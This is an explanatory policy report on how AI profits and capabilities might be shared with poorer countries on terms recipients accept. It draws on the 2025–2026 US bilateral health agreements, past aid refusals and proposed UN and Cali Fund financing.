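# How to share AI gains between countries on terms that recipients accept

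## What is to be shared, and what counts as acceptance

International AI benefit sharing means deliberately giving other countries part of the gains from artificial intelligence, beyond what markets spread. These gains are the profits, tax revenue, share value and useful capabilities that come from building and using AI. Most go to a few countries, above all the United States. Researchers, UN bodies, governments and AI companies have proposed giving poorer countries a part as money, capital, computing power or access to AI models, and a few small programmes of this kind already exist.

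*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who contributed nothing directly to it. Its five arguments draw on human rights, beneficence, the accident of birth, the shared stock of human knowledge and injustice in the global economy. The paper separates this claim from any right to a say in governing the technology, and it leaves open how benefits should be transferred in practice. A recipient government may care as much about having a say as about the money, and it can refuse an offer if it dislikes the terms.

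### Where the gains arise

AI reaches its users through a chain of suppliers. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, divides this chain into five layers: computing power, infrastructure such as data centres and cloud services, data tools, models, and applications. The 20 largest AI firms are headquartered in the United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. The top seven are all American, and their combined market value is more than twice that of the other 13.

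Costs explain much of this. Each layer takes a large investment up front, but unit costs can then fall as the business grows. A firm already in one layer can often enter the next more cheaply than a newcomer. The listed American giants worked in two of the five layers on average in the early 2000s, and now work in three or four.

The division of profit between layers of the AI industry shifts quickly. NVIDIA, the American company that designs many of the leading AI chips, made a profit of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in the three months to 25 October 2026. Four quarters of such profit would equal roughly 0.2% of world output. In May, *AI Value Capture*, an analysis by Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) for the research firm SemiAnalysis, argued that model developers were now capturing all the value, after years in which infrastructure suppliers had captured it. It put the annualised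 revenue of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at over $44 billion, up from $9 billion at the start of the year. NVIDIA's later results seem to show that "all" was too strong. Still, a levy or a shareholding in a single layer could miss the profit if it moves to another. Writers on the subject often use the term "windfall" for AI profits that are far above what companies normally earn and large enough to matter against world output.

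Firms and people who use AI also gain, mostly in time. Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, matched conversations with Claude to occupations, estimated the hours that users saved, and priced those hours at local wages. Scaled up to the whole market, the saving came to about $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of the combined GDP of 86 countries. Other scaling assumptions give $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion, and the figure measures labour cost, not added output. Low-income countries account for a disproportionately small part of the saving, because wages there are lower and because use clusters in a few occupations. Using a model of the world economy, Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, similarly estimate that AI's effect on growth in advanced economies could be more than double its effect in low-income ones, and that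 better preparation and access would probably not close the gap.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) points out that the countries that host the chips and the model developers also set the tax rates on them. In other countries, part of the income from capital and AI may go to owners abroad, a possibility that *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) includes in its model. Measured inequality among residents would then fall while their total income shrank, so a designer who looked only at inequality figures would mistake the loss for progress.

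Markets may spread some of the gains without any help, an objection that *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research institute the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), takes seriously. People in more than 150 countries have downloaded open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run, and the price of using the leading models has kept falling. But use has still diverged. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimates that 27.5% of people aged 15 to 64 in the Global North used a generative AI product in the first quarter, compared with 15.4% in the South, a wider gap than before. Klinova, who leads work on AI for development at the UN's innovation lab, adds that cheap technology can arrive without much development around it, as in villages where smartphones are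 common but the houses have dirt floors and no sanitation.

### What can change hands

Dennis and colleagues sort possible transfers into three families, which follow the supply chain from inputs to profits.

*Development resources* are what a country needs to build or adapt AI: compute, skilled people, data, and knowledge of training methods. Compute means the specialised chips, data centres and electricity for training and running models. A giver can ship chips, pay for cloud time or contribute to a shared pool, much as several states pooled resources for particle physics at CERN.

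*Access to systems* means using AI that others build. Model access is the right to use an AI model that someone else runs, either through an application or through a programming interface that lets a country's own software send requests to the model. Access to systems also includes open-weight models.

*Financial proceeds* are a share of the money made from AI. Companies could pay it out under an advance pledge such as the Windfall Clause. Governments could tax AI profits and spend more on aid, or pay into a common fund like the one the UN has proposed.

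The GovAI classification also counts shares in AI companies as financial proceeds, but there are good reasons to treat *capital* as a fourth family. Cash is gone once the recipient spends it, and each year's payment depends on a new decision by the giver. An endowment is money invested for a country so that it can spend the returns and keep the capital. It can pay out for decades, though it carries market risk and needs a competent body to hold it. The value of an endowment of AI shares also tends to rise when AI companies prosper, which may be when AI disrupts other people's work the most.

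The four families differ in what they require of the recipient and in their revocability, meaning how easily and quickly the giver can take back or switch off what it has given.

| Family | What the recipient gets | What it needs in order to use it | Revocability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development resources | Chips or cloud time, training, data, know-how | Electricity, connections and specialists, all at once | High for cloud time, low for skills |
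| Access to systems | Use of a hosted model, or a copy of an open-weight one | Devices, internet, a model that works in local languages | High for hosted models, almost none for a downloaded copy |
| Financial proceeds | Money for the government or for individuals | Working budget or payment systems | High for future payments, low for past ones |
| Capital | Shares or an endowment | A body that can hold and manage assets | Depends on who has legal control |

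The old dispute in aid over whether money is better than goods also applies to sharing AI gains. Budget support is money paid into a government's own budget, which the government spends through its own systems. An in-kind transfer is a specific good or service, such as computing time. Dennis and colleagues expect recipients to value money more than goods of equal worth, since money can buy AI or anything else. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh lean toward technology. They think it often helps, whereas aid money comes with conditions and distortions, and they cite the good that telephones have done in low-income countries. But telephones spread largely because people bought them, so that record is weak evidence about technology that a foreign government picks and donates.

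Earmarking a transfer does not settle what it ends up funding, because the transfer can free the recipient's own money for other uses. The degree to which this happens is called fungibility. If a donor pays for AI tools in clinics and the health ministry cuts its own clinic budget by the same sum, the donor has in effect paid for whatever the ministry buys with the money it saved.

Every family of transfers depends on absorptive capacity, the skills, institutions and infrastructure a country needs to put a transfer to use. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, and in sub-Saharan Africa only 37% were online in 2023, according to figures Dennis and colleagues collected. *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, an IMF working paper by Imam and Temple (2026), recommends building this capacity and cutting the cost of learning to use AI, rather than concentrating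 on access alone. Similarly, the *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* (November 2026), from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, found that access does not by itself ensure benefit, partly because models perform much worse in many underrepresented languages.

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) offers another classification, with three pillars: redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with capacity building, and the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. The third pillar limits sharing, and its inclusion suggests that security will come up in any negotiation over chips or advanced models.

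### Motives that pull a design apart

Dennis and colleagues find three motives behind calls for benefit sharing. The first is growth, which includes higher incomes, better services and some protection for countries where AI may erode the advantage of cheap labour. The second is technological self-determination, a nation's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology to suit its own needs without undue outside control. The third is the giver's geopolitical interest. A leading AI state may want partners who will enforce its export controls, agree to safety standards or buy from its companies instead of a rival's.

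How a government spends a fixed sum on computing power for a poorer country depends on its aims. If it cares about growth, cloud time from existing data centres abroad is attractive, because local developers can start at once and no money is spent on hardware that is hard to resell. If it cares about the recipient's self-determination, it would put more of the money into machines inside the country, engineers to run them and open-weight models, and would accept a slower start. If it has geopolitical aims, it would supply the cloud time through its own companies and attach conditions, perhaps a ban on using a rival's equipment.

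The three designs differ most on whether the provider can withdraw the benefit. A provider can expand, reduce or withdraw cloud access as needs change, which looks efficient to a giver focused on growth but is a risk for the recipient. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that has planned around a benefit may end up more vulnerable after a sudden withdrawal than if it had never received it. Clare, Manning and Dennis observe in their summary of *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that a state with geopolitical aims may see the same dependence as an advantage.

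The word "sharing" is itself in dispute. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, write that it may mirror dependency, and that talk of "benefits" appears to deny the extractive roots of the profits. They also expect rivalry between the United States and China to shape what either country offers. Recipients also make demands that money alone would not meet. In September 2026, developing nations called for a greater role in shaping the rules on AI, according to a Reuters story that Dunya News ran as *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026).

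### Three stages of acceptance

Acceptance, as the term is used here, has three stages.

- **Signature.** The recipient government agrees to the terms. Some governments stop here, as several did with recent health agreements.
- **Survival at home.** Parliament, the courts and the public let the deal stand. A minister can sign in an afternoon and still lose the vote, the lawsuit or the next election.
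- **Continued use.** The country keeps using what it gets after the opening ceremony, when it has to find the electricity, the staff and the repair budget.

A deal can fail at any of these stages, for different reasons. Conditionality, meaning the requirements a recipient must meet to receive or keep a transfer, can prevent a signature. Keeping those requirements secret can lead a parliament or court to reject the deal later. Continued use depends more on absorptive capacity, which is the recipient's ability to use what it receives, and on whether the giver keeps paying. Recipients have reason to doubt that it will. The UN has long asked rich countries to spend 0.7% of national income on aid, and in 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded that target.

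Even a deal that passes all three stages may do little for most citizens. Fan and Nguyen built an index of how far AI's gains tilt towards well-paid occupations, relative to the number of people who work in them, with zero meaning no tilt. The United States scores 0.49, and Tanzania, where fewer than 5% of workers are in professional occupations, scores 0.98. If a Tanzanian government accepted free model access in good faith, nearly all of the direct gain would at first go to that small group. The index may exaggerate the tilt because its data come from a single provider whose users have leaned towards software engineering. It also fell in 53 of 110 countries between November 2025 and February 2026. Internet access is uneven too. One study that Dennis and colleagues cite found that 47% of urban residents in sub-Saharan Africa were online, compared with 12% of rural residents.

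Governments also have their own interests. An official may welcome money that eases this year's budget or AI tools that make surveillance cheaper, and the public may want neither. A government may also block direct payments because they bypass the treasury, even though its citizens would gladly take them. Dennis and colleagues warn that payments through the state raise worries about transparency and political interference, while payments around it leave outsiders deciding who gets what inside another country. Acceptance therefore shows that a transfer can last, but who gains from it has to be checked separately.

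### The order of decisions

The designer of a transfer does best to start with what recipients have refused, because a term that caused earlier agreements to fail can rule out a whole design before anyone spends money on it. The next step is to find a source of funds that will outlast a change of government or a fall in share prices. The source narrows the choice of form, since yearly tax revenue suits budget support and a one-off gift of shares suits an endowment. Once the form is clear, the designer can see what the giver could switch off and how to limit the damage if it does. The designer can then write the terms, including conditions, votes and the right to refuse. The last step is to test the whole offer against one country's actual budget, power supply and politics, because terms that look sound separately may not work together there.

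## What recipient governments have refused and what they have signed

Few governments have yet had to respond to a large offer of AI gains, so the best evidence on what recipients accept comes from other transfers. The closest test is a set of health agreements that the United States began negotiating in late 2025. It offered dozens of governments similar templates, so their answers are easier to compare than most decisions about aid. By 8 October 2026, 36 governments had signed. Zimbabwe, Ghana and Zambia rejected the first text the United States offered them, and in December a Kenyan court annulled the agreement Kenya's government had signed.

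The agreements also resemble a possible AI deal because American negotiators asked for health data in return for money, and large sets of health records are valuable for training AI models.

### The American template

The United States dismantled USAID, its aid agency, in early 2025. The State Department now offers each country several years of health funding under a memorandum of understanding (MOU). U.S. funding falls over the period, and the recipient promises to spend more of its own money. The 36 MOUs total $27.2 billion, of which recipients are to provide $11.1 billion, according to a State Department release that allAfrica ran as *U.S. and Zambia Sign Global Health Partnership* (2026).

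In *Human Rights Assessment of the 2025-2026 US Bilateral Health Agreements* (2026), Human Rights Watch compared seven of the signed agreements. All seven let the United States reduce or stop funding if the recipient misses targets for its own health spending or for results such as lower HIV rates. They also give American officials access to data to check compliance with US law, including the limits on using aid to pay for abortions. Six commit the recipient to negotiate a wider data-sharing arrangement. Five refer to sharing specimens, meaning samples and genetic sequences from diseases that could cause an epidemic.

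A separate agreement sets the terms for specimens. The recipient must start sending them within five days of an American request, and the template allows the United States to pass them to up to ten outside organisations, such as drug companies. If a vaccine or treatment comes "primarily" from those specimens, the country that sent them gets priority, but only after the United States has met its own needs. Public Citizen, an American campaign group, points out in *Trump Pathogen Agreements and Global Equity Proposals* that many vaccines draw on samples from several countries. The United States could therefore argue that the promise does not apply.

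Some governments improved these terms without leaving the negotiations. Of the seven specimen agreements that Public Citizen examined, three differ from the template on benefits. Uganda obtained a promise of access in proportion to its needs. Mozambique, Nigeria and Uganda can redirect MOU money to buy the resulting products, and the United States has to tell them when it passes their samples on. However, the same three agreements drop the limit of ten on the number of outside organisations that can receive the samples.

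Officials in Kenya and Tanzania say their governments signed the health MOU without any specimen agreement. A government could evidently refuse one part of the package and still be offered money, but few outsiders could have known this at the time because the State Department did not release most of the texts.

### Uganda and Kenya sign

Uganda signed on 10 December 2025 and is to receive up to $1.7 billion over five years. In return, the United States gets direct, real-time access to nine of Uganda's health data systems for seven years, according to ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom that reviewed the data agreement. One of them manages individual patients' electronic records.

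The agreement calls for aggregated data with all identifying details removed. It allows sensitive personal data to be shared only if the people concerned consent, an international health emergency is under way and no other method would deliver the information in time. Privacy experts told ProPublica that people can sometimes be identified from anonymised records, and that the deal does not make clear who will see the data. The State Department answered that it receives only the kind of aggregated data that HIV and malaria programmes have shared for years.

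Vincent Lin of Partners in Health, a medical charity, calculated that by 2030 Uganda will receive 45% less American health funding than when President Trump returned to office. Frank Ssekamwa, a Ugandan lawyer who works on digital rights, described the choice as one between exploitation and death. A signature under that kind of pressure is weak evidence that a government finds the terms fair. It may also be a poor guide to what the government would sign in an AI deal, where lives would rarely depend on the answer.

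Kenya had signed six days earlier, at a ceremony in Washington. It was to receive $1.6 billion over five years and provide access to health data for seven. Opposition began before the ceremony, when an activist wrote on X that he had seen a sample specimen agreement and a legal analysis that found it would break Kenyan law. Within days a senator, Okiya Omtatah, and a consumer federation had gone to court, arguing that the deal threatened patients' privacy and bypassed Parliament. The High Court suspended the deal on 19 December 2025.

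The courts then changed direction more than once. A temporary order in May 2026 let work go ahead. In October the Court of Appeal set the suspension aside, according to a Capital FM story carried by allAfrica, *Court of Appeal Clears Kenya-U.S. Health Deal* (2026). The judges reasoned that a longer delay could interrupt treatment for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, and that this harm outweighed the risk of proceeding while the case continued.

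On 8 December 2026 Judge Patricia Nyaundi of the High Court decided the case itself, declaring both the health framework and the data-sharing agreement unconstitutional and void with immediate effect. KELIN, a Kenyan health and human rights organisation, described the ruling in *High Court of Kenya Declares the Kenya – USA Health Cooperation Framework…* (2026). The judge found that the government had not met the constitution's requirements for public participation, transparency and accountability. She held that the agreement was binding, though not a treaty, and that the executive could not commit Kenyans to it without meaningful participation. She also refused the government's request to delay the ruling's effect by 30 days.

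According to KELIN's summary, the ruling concerns how the government made the agreements and leaves open whether seven years of data access would be lawful after proper consultation. Two weeks earlier, the US envoy had defended the pact by saying that patient data was anonymised, according to The Rio Times' *US Envoy Defends Kenya Health Data Deal* (2026). Even if that was correct, it did not address the court's reason for ruling against the agreement. A giver who wants a deal to last in a country like Kenya needs to know which bodies must see the text before anyone signs it.

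The Kenyan case also shows how disruptive late rejection is. Zimbabwe knew by February 2026 that it would have to find other money. Kenya's health service had an agreement that was suspended, then allowed to proceed, then invalidated, and patients' treatment depended on each decision.

### Zimbabwe and Ghana refuse

The United States offered Zimbabwe $367 million over five years. In a leaked letter, Zimbabwe's foreign affairs secretary told officials that the president wanted all talks to stop and called the memorandum of understanding "clearly lopsided". According to *Zambia and Zimbabwe Back Away From 'Prescriptive' US Health Deals* (Cullinan, 2026), the government said publicly that Zimbabwe would have handed over biological samples and data for years without a guarantee that its people could get any resulting vaccine, test or treatment. It also said that the United States would not have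 shared its own data on disease outbreaks.

Zimbabwe also had a diplomatic reason to refuse. It was one of the leaders of the African governments negotiating a common system at the World Health Organization (WHO). Under that system, countries that share information on pathogens would get a share of the resulting products. A separate deal with the United States, which had left the WHO, would have weakened a position that Zimbabwe was asking its neighbours to hold.

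Zimbabwe's refusal cost it American health funding. The United States ended its health programmes there, which had supported HIV treatment for 1.2 million people, at the end of September 2026, a month before the malaria season. *Health Crisis Looms for Zimbabwe Following US Withdrawal of Aid* (Moyo, 2026) cites an estimate by the campaign group Health GAP that American money made up 54% of the country's health spending. It also reports a projection of more than 75,000 new HIV infections within a year if American HIV funding stopped completely and no one replaced any of it. That is a worst case, since Zimbabwe has its own AIDS levy and has promised to raise health spending to 15% of its budget.

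Malaria cases and deaths in Zimbabwe had nearly doubled by mid-April 2026 compared with the year before. Save the Children, a charity that helped run the country's largest malaria programme, blames earlier American cuts that closed the programme ahead of schedule. The rise should not be counted as an effect of refusing the MOU, because it came before September.

Some of those who stood to lose most disagreed with their government. The national college of public health physicians and a network of people living with HIV both urged it to reopen talks. Refusing, like signing, is a government's choice, and it may harm other people.

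The American ambassador, Pamela Tremont, said the relationship would now shift from aid to trade and investment, according to The Zimbabwean's *US ends health programmes in Zimbabwe after government rejects MOU* (2026). She named artificial intelligence and mining among the promising fields. Zimbabwe could still make commercial deals after refusing one kind of transfer, though these would not help patients in the short run.

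Ghana's Cabinet turned down a smaller US health deal, worth about $109 million over five years. *US Seeks to Amend or Remove Disputed Clauses in $109m Health Deal* (2026) reports that the Cabinet was concerned about how health information would be handled, national sovereignty, the money Ghana would have to commit and limits on the powers of its food and drug regulator. President John Mahama, whose use of the word "humiliating" made headlines, told an audience in New York in September that Ghana would have had to hand over its pathogen profile and medical records, according to The Ghanaian Chronicle's *Beyond "Humiliating"* (2026).

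Washington then offered to discuss changing or removing the clauses that Ghana disliked. *Gov't reviews revised US health financing proposal after initial rejection* (2026) reports that by 20 October Ghana's health minister was studying a revised proposal and denied being under any pressure to accept it. Ghana's first refusal therefore led to further negotiation, unlike Zimbabwe's, which ended the talks.

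### What Zambia gained between two texts

Zambia is the most informative case because its government rejected one version of the agreement and signed another. Zambia was due to sign in December 2025. A leaked draft offered $1.012 billion over five years, down from an earlier offer of $1.5 billion. In return, Zambia would have shared health data for 10 years and information on dangerous pathogens for 25.

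The draft also made health funding depend on minerals in Zambia, a major copper producer that also has cobalt. Human Rights Watch found that section 6.2 would have made the whole MOU conditional on a separate "Bilateral Compact". According to the New York Times, the compact would have required major reforms in how Zambia governs its minerals and other key sectors. Neither government has published the compact, so anyone asked to judge the health agreement would have seen only part of the deal.

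American negotiators suspended health talks with Zambia in December 2025 because it was not engaging on the compact. A leaked memo to the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, later set out how the United States might use its health aid as pressure, discussing "the potential use of sticks", including a public withdrawal of support on a massive scale. Zambia still asked for revisions and did not sign in the months that followed.

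On 8 October 2026 Zambia signed a different agreement. The United States plans to provide $1.52 billion over five years, about 50% more than in the leaked draft, and Zambia has committed $975 million in new health spending. Zambia's health minister, Roma Chilengi, said that the text made no reference to specimen sharing and that the clauses on individual health data had been "completely removed". Imray and Zimba (2026), in *Zambia to sign revised U.S. health deal without patient data*, reported the announcement for the Associated Press.

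Under the agreement, the United States will still help Zambia expand electronic medical records and connect its data systems, which could matter if a later government agrees to share the data in them. The link to minerals may also return. *Zambia agrees health deal with US after resolving dispute* (Motsoeneng, 2026) reports that Zambia still had a minerals deal to settle with Washington when it signed. Public Citizen's collection of texts, *U.S. Bilateral Health Agreements*, has only an unsigned draft for Zambia, so outsiders have to rely on the minister's description of what was removed.

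### How much the comparison can bear

The table sets the five cases side by side. The third column divides the average yearly sum by the country's population in 2025.

| Country | US money over five years | Per person per year | Data and specimens | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda | Up to $1.7 billion | About $7 | Seven years of access to nine systems; specimens | Signed |
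| Kenya | $1.6 billion | About $6 | Seven years of data; no specimen agreement | Signed, then annulled |
| Zimbabwe | $367 million | About $4 | Data and samples without guaranteed products | Refused; US health aid ended |
| Ghana | $109 million | About $0.60 | Medical records and pathogen profile | Refused; revised offer under study in October |
| Zambia | $1.52 billion | About $14 | Clauses removed, according to the minister | Signed after ten months' delay |

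Bargaining power, which the clauses don't show, probably explains part of the pattern. Zambia had copper that the United States wanted, and it got more money per person than any of the others. Ghana had little to lose, since the offer came to about 60 cents a year per citizen. Zimbabwe depended heavily on American money but had few ways to make Washington reconsider.

Zimbabwe objected to the data demand, the missing guarantee of products, the lack of reciprocity and the damage to the WHO talks. We can't tell from one refusal whether it would have signed if three of these four problems had been solved. In Zambia, the data and specimen clauses were removed, but the money also rose by half, so removing the clauses may not have been enough on its own.

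The reasons governments give also call for some caution. In August 2026 the US embassy in Harare disputed a Zimbabwean minister's account of what the Americans had wanted the data for (New Zimbabwe, *U.S. Disputes Zimbabwean Govt's Recent Account On $365 Million Health Deal*, via allAfrica, 2026). Relations between the two countries were already poor. A leaked State Department memo from early 2026 listed Zimbabwe among seven African countries that would lose all American humanitarian aid. But that alone does not explain Zimbabwe's refusal, because Burkina Faso, Cameroon, Malawi and Niger were on the same list and signed health MOUs.

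At least 11 governments accepted specimen agreements much like the one Zimbabwe rejected, which is the strongest argument against reading too much into any clause. A contested clause does seem to make refusal more likely, especially when the recipient can do without the money or has something the giver wants.

Refusals may also be underreported. According to local media, Namibia rejected some of the same clauses. In September 2026 the United States announced it would phase out funding for Namibia's HIV programme, but neither government has publicly connected the two events.

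### Refusals with other motives

Governments have also turned down help that came with few written conditions. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, which killed more than 10,000 people in India, the Indian government declined relief from foreign states. Prime Minister Manmohan Singh said the country could cope on its own and would ask if it needed help. Meanwhile, India sent naval ships and supplies to Sri Lanka, the Maldives and Indonesia. The government wanted India to act as a power that gives aid, and accepting relief would have undercut that.

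India did, however, take loans from the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank for reconstruction. A borrower takes on debt but has the standing of a client who will repay. For a government that cares about status, the form of a transfer can matter more than its generosity. An AI company might do better to offer such a government a joint venture, a discount or a purchase on good terms than a donated programme.

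In 2002, Zambia refused maize from the United States because it feared harm from the genetically modified grain it included. Nearly three million Zambians faced food shortages at the time. President Levy Mwanawasa's government first declined the maize, then sent scientists abroad to study the question, and confirmed the refusal in October. It argued that no one knew enough about the health effects on people who eat maize at most meals. It also feared that farmers would plant some of the grain, which could spread its genes to local varieties and endanger exports to Europe.

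Milling the genetically modified maize would have kept farmers from planting it, and several of Zambia's neighbours accepted it in that form. Zambia refused even milled maize because it also had safety concerns and did not trust American assurances that the food was safe. The World Food Programme had to look for other supplies. President Mwanawasa's critics thought it reckless to turn food away during a shortage, while his supporters thought a poor country had the same right to be cautious that European governments claimed.

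In 2006 Indonesia, then the country worst affected by the H5N1 strain of bird flu, stopped sending virus samples to the WHO's surveillance network. It objected that other countries could use the samples to make vaccines that Indonesians might never get. The refusal led to a framework, adopted by the WHO's members in 2011, that links the sharing of flu viruses to legal guarantees on access to products. Public Citizen treats this episode as the background to today's dispute over specimens.

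African governments have since proposed a broader version. During a health emergency, manufacturers would set aside 20% of the relevant products as they make them, half as donations and half at cost. The WHO would distribute them according to need, whatever country the original samples came from. Zimbabwe and its allies are willing to share pathogens if they get a definite quantity of products in return. African governments could accept similar terms from AI developers who want data in African languages or from African hospitals. A fixed amount of free model use is easier for a government to defend at home than a promise of priority.

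### What governments asked for on AI in September 2026

Evidence of what recipient governments want on AI itself comes mainly from speeches. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements by 11 governments during the General Assembly's opening debates.

Recipient governments most often ask for a say in the rules for AI. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados argued that every state should have the chance to shape rules for a technology that will affect them all. South Africa's foreign minister wanted an African stake in those rules, and Türkiye's president called for a UN convention.

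Other speakers concentrated on capability. Bangladesh asked for technology transfer, skills and affordable access. The Democratic Republic of the Congo backed a proposed fund for building AI capacity. India defended each nation's right to develop its own models. In 2016 it had barred Free Basics, Facebook's free but limited internet service. An offer of free access to a foreign model would meet Bangladesh's request for affordable access but do little for India's aim.

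Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, took seriously the case for leading countries to slow the development of the most advanced AI, but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Recipient governments are likely to have the same suspicion of a benefit-sharing offer that comes with limits on advanced models or chips, even if the limits have a sound safety reason.

The governments had no common position. In its statement, Nigeria rejected an approach that starts from the risks and said it would not surrender its technological future "to paranoia". Argentina's president opposed regulating AI in advance and promised companies tax incentives. A single package centred on a seat on a regulatory body might appeal to Barbados but not to Argentina.

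Minerals came up here too, but this time recipients raised them. South Africa and the Democratic Republic of the Congo both connected AI to the raw materials they supply, and South Africa wanted more of the processing done on the continent. These governments do not seem to object to linking AI to minerals in itself. Zambia's difficulty was with an unpublished agreement on which its health funding would depend.

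None of the 11 summaries mentions a cash share of AI profits, but the selection is small, and the absence may only mean that few governments expect such an offer. Governments also give up nothing by making demands in speeches. The Democratic Republic of the Congo and Nigeria both signed health MOUs and specimen agreements with the United States, so a government that asks for equal standing at the UN may still accept much less when it needs the money.

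### Clauses that predict refusal

The checklist below collects terms that led a government to refuse a transfer or a court to annul one, along with one objection that a government has so far only voiced. The last column suggests a possible equivalent in an AI deal. The list omits co-financing because all seven texts that Human Rights Watch compared require some form of it and their governments still signed, although Ghana named its financial commitments among its objections.

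| Term | Case | Possible equivalent in an AI deal |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient's duties last longer than the money | Zambia's draft: five years of funding, 10 of data, 25 of pathogen information | The provider keeps access to government data after free model use ends |
| The recipient supplies raw material without a guaranteed share of the product | Zimbabwe, 2026; Indonesia, 2006 | A developer trains on local data and gives no right to use the resulting model |
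| Help in one field depends on a concession in another | Zambia's draft: health funding tied to a minerals compact | Computing power in exchange for mining rights |
| The recipient's regulator loses some of its powers | Ghana, 2026: limits on the food and drug authority | A promise not to regulate the giver's AI companies |
| The giver gains access to citizens' records | Ghana, 2026; the lawsuits in Kenya | The provider stores what clinics and ministries enter into the model |
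| A bilateral deal undercuts a joint negotiating position | Zimbabwe, 2026: the WHO talks on pathogens | A duty to adopt the giver's AI standards while UN talks continue |
| The government signs before the public has had a say | Kenya: annulled in December 2026 | A confidential contract between a ministry and an AI company |
| The recipient fears harm that it could not reverse | Zambia, 2002: genetically modified maize | A system that a ministry cannot replace without losing its records |
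| Accepting would mark the country as needy | India, 2004 | A donated programme, announced by the giver, for a country that wants to be a partner |
| A few states or companies decide who gets access | Pakistan at the UN, 2026: an objection, not yet a refusal | Model access that the giver can narrow on safety grounds without consulting the recipient |

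## Finding a source of money that lasts

A deal can avoid every clause on that list and still fail because nobody pays for it after the first few years. The money could come from voluntary gifts by governments and foundations, advance commitments by AI companies, taxes, or a resource that states agree to own in common. These sources also differ in how strong a claim they give the recipient. A donor can stop giving at any time. Under a contract, the payer owes the money, but only on the terms both sides signed. A country with a right to the money can claim it without the payer agreeing again, as a state does when it taxes a sale on its own territory.

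### Voluntary contributions

In September 2024 an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General recommended a global fund to give every country a minimum of skills, computing power, data and models for AI. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, set out ways to pay for it the following July in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). The fund would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and spend it over two to four years, mostly in the countries with the least AI capacity. Guterres later settled on $3 billion, which he called less than 1% of a single technology company's annual revenue, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026).

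For the largest companies, $3 billion is a small sum. Four quarters like NVIDIA's latest would bring in $463 billion, and $3 billion is 0.65% of that. Each recipient would also get little. If the 92 countries that the UN classes as vulnerable shared the money equally over three years, each would get about $11 million a year.

The fund has moved slowly. Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Guterres was still promising to present recommendations for it "soon". In November a summit on AI safety in Barbados urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, and participants proposed regional pools of shared processors. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported the appeal but no pledge of money. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will decide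 how hard to push for the fund.

Under one of the UN's financing options, large technology platforms would donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of "relevant technology transactions". Raising $1 billion a year would require $2 trillion of such transactions at the top rate and $10 trillion at the bottom rate. The UN cites as a precedent the charge on airline tickets that helps fund Unitaid, a global health agency, and has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006. But France and several other countries imposed that charge on passengers by law, so the example supports a tax rather than voluntary donations.

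Vaccine bonds are a better precedent for money that lasts, because donors are legally bound to keep paying. Governments pledge money for 10 to 20 years, the World Bank turns those pledges into bonds, and Gavi, the vaccine alliance, gets the proceeds at once. This nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years. The bonds make money available sooner but don't add to it, since the donors' later payments go to the bondholders. The United Nations suggests the same method for data centres, but it would be harder to use there than for vaccines, because AI chips would probably need replacing well before the donors had finished paying for them.

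In a debt swap, a creditor cancels part of what a country owes, and the country spends the same amount on AI infrastructure and skills. The government gets no new cash. If it was never going to repay the debt in full, the swap obliges it to spend money it would otherwise have kept.

Voluntary donations can raise large sums. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002. But it has to ask its donors for more money every three years, and in November 2025 they pledged $11.3 billion, down from $15.7 billion in the previous round and short of the $18 billion target. The AI fund would have even less claim on its donors' future budgets. The UN's plan allows for a fixed lifetime and an exit strategy, and it puts donors on the steering committee with UN bodies and representatives of the recipients.

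### The Cali Fund

The Cali Fund is the closest test of whether companies will voluntarily pay for something they take from poorer countries. It opened in February 2025 under the UN's biodiversity convention and concerns digital sequence information, the genetic code of plants, animals and microbes stored in databases. Drug, seed and cosmetics companies use these data, and many of the species come from developing countries.

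According to the Cali Fund's *MPTF Office Generic Annual Narrative Report* (2026), a company that uses such data should contribute if it exceeds two of three thresholds, averaged over three years: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. The indicative rate is 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue. At least half of the money is for indigenous peoples and local communities.

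Devex's *The problem with zombie funds* puts the Cali Fund's goal at $1 billion a year. The first contribution, in November 2025, was $1,000 from TierraViva AI, a start-up that told the convention's secretariat it was too small for the rules to apply to it (TierraViva AI, 2025). Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company, had pledged earlier but had still paid nothing when Carbon Brief published *Cali Fund aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation*. The fund could not afford its own secretariat, so the convention's staff ran it part-time. At the end of October 2026 it was still "nearly empty", according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026).

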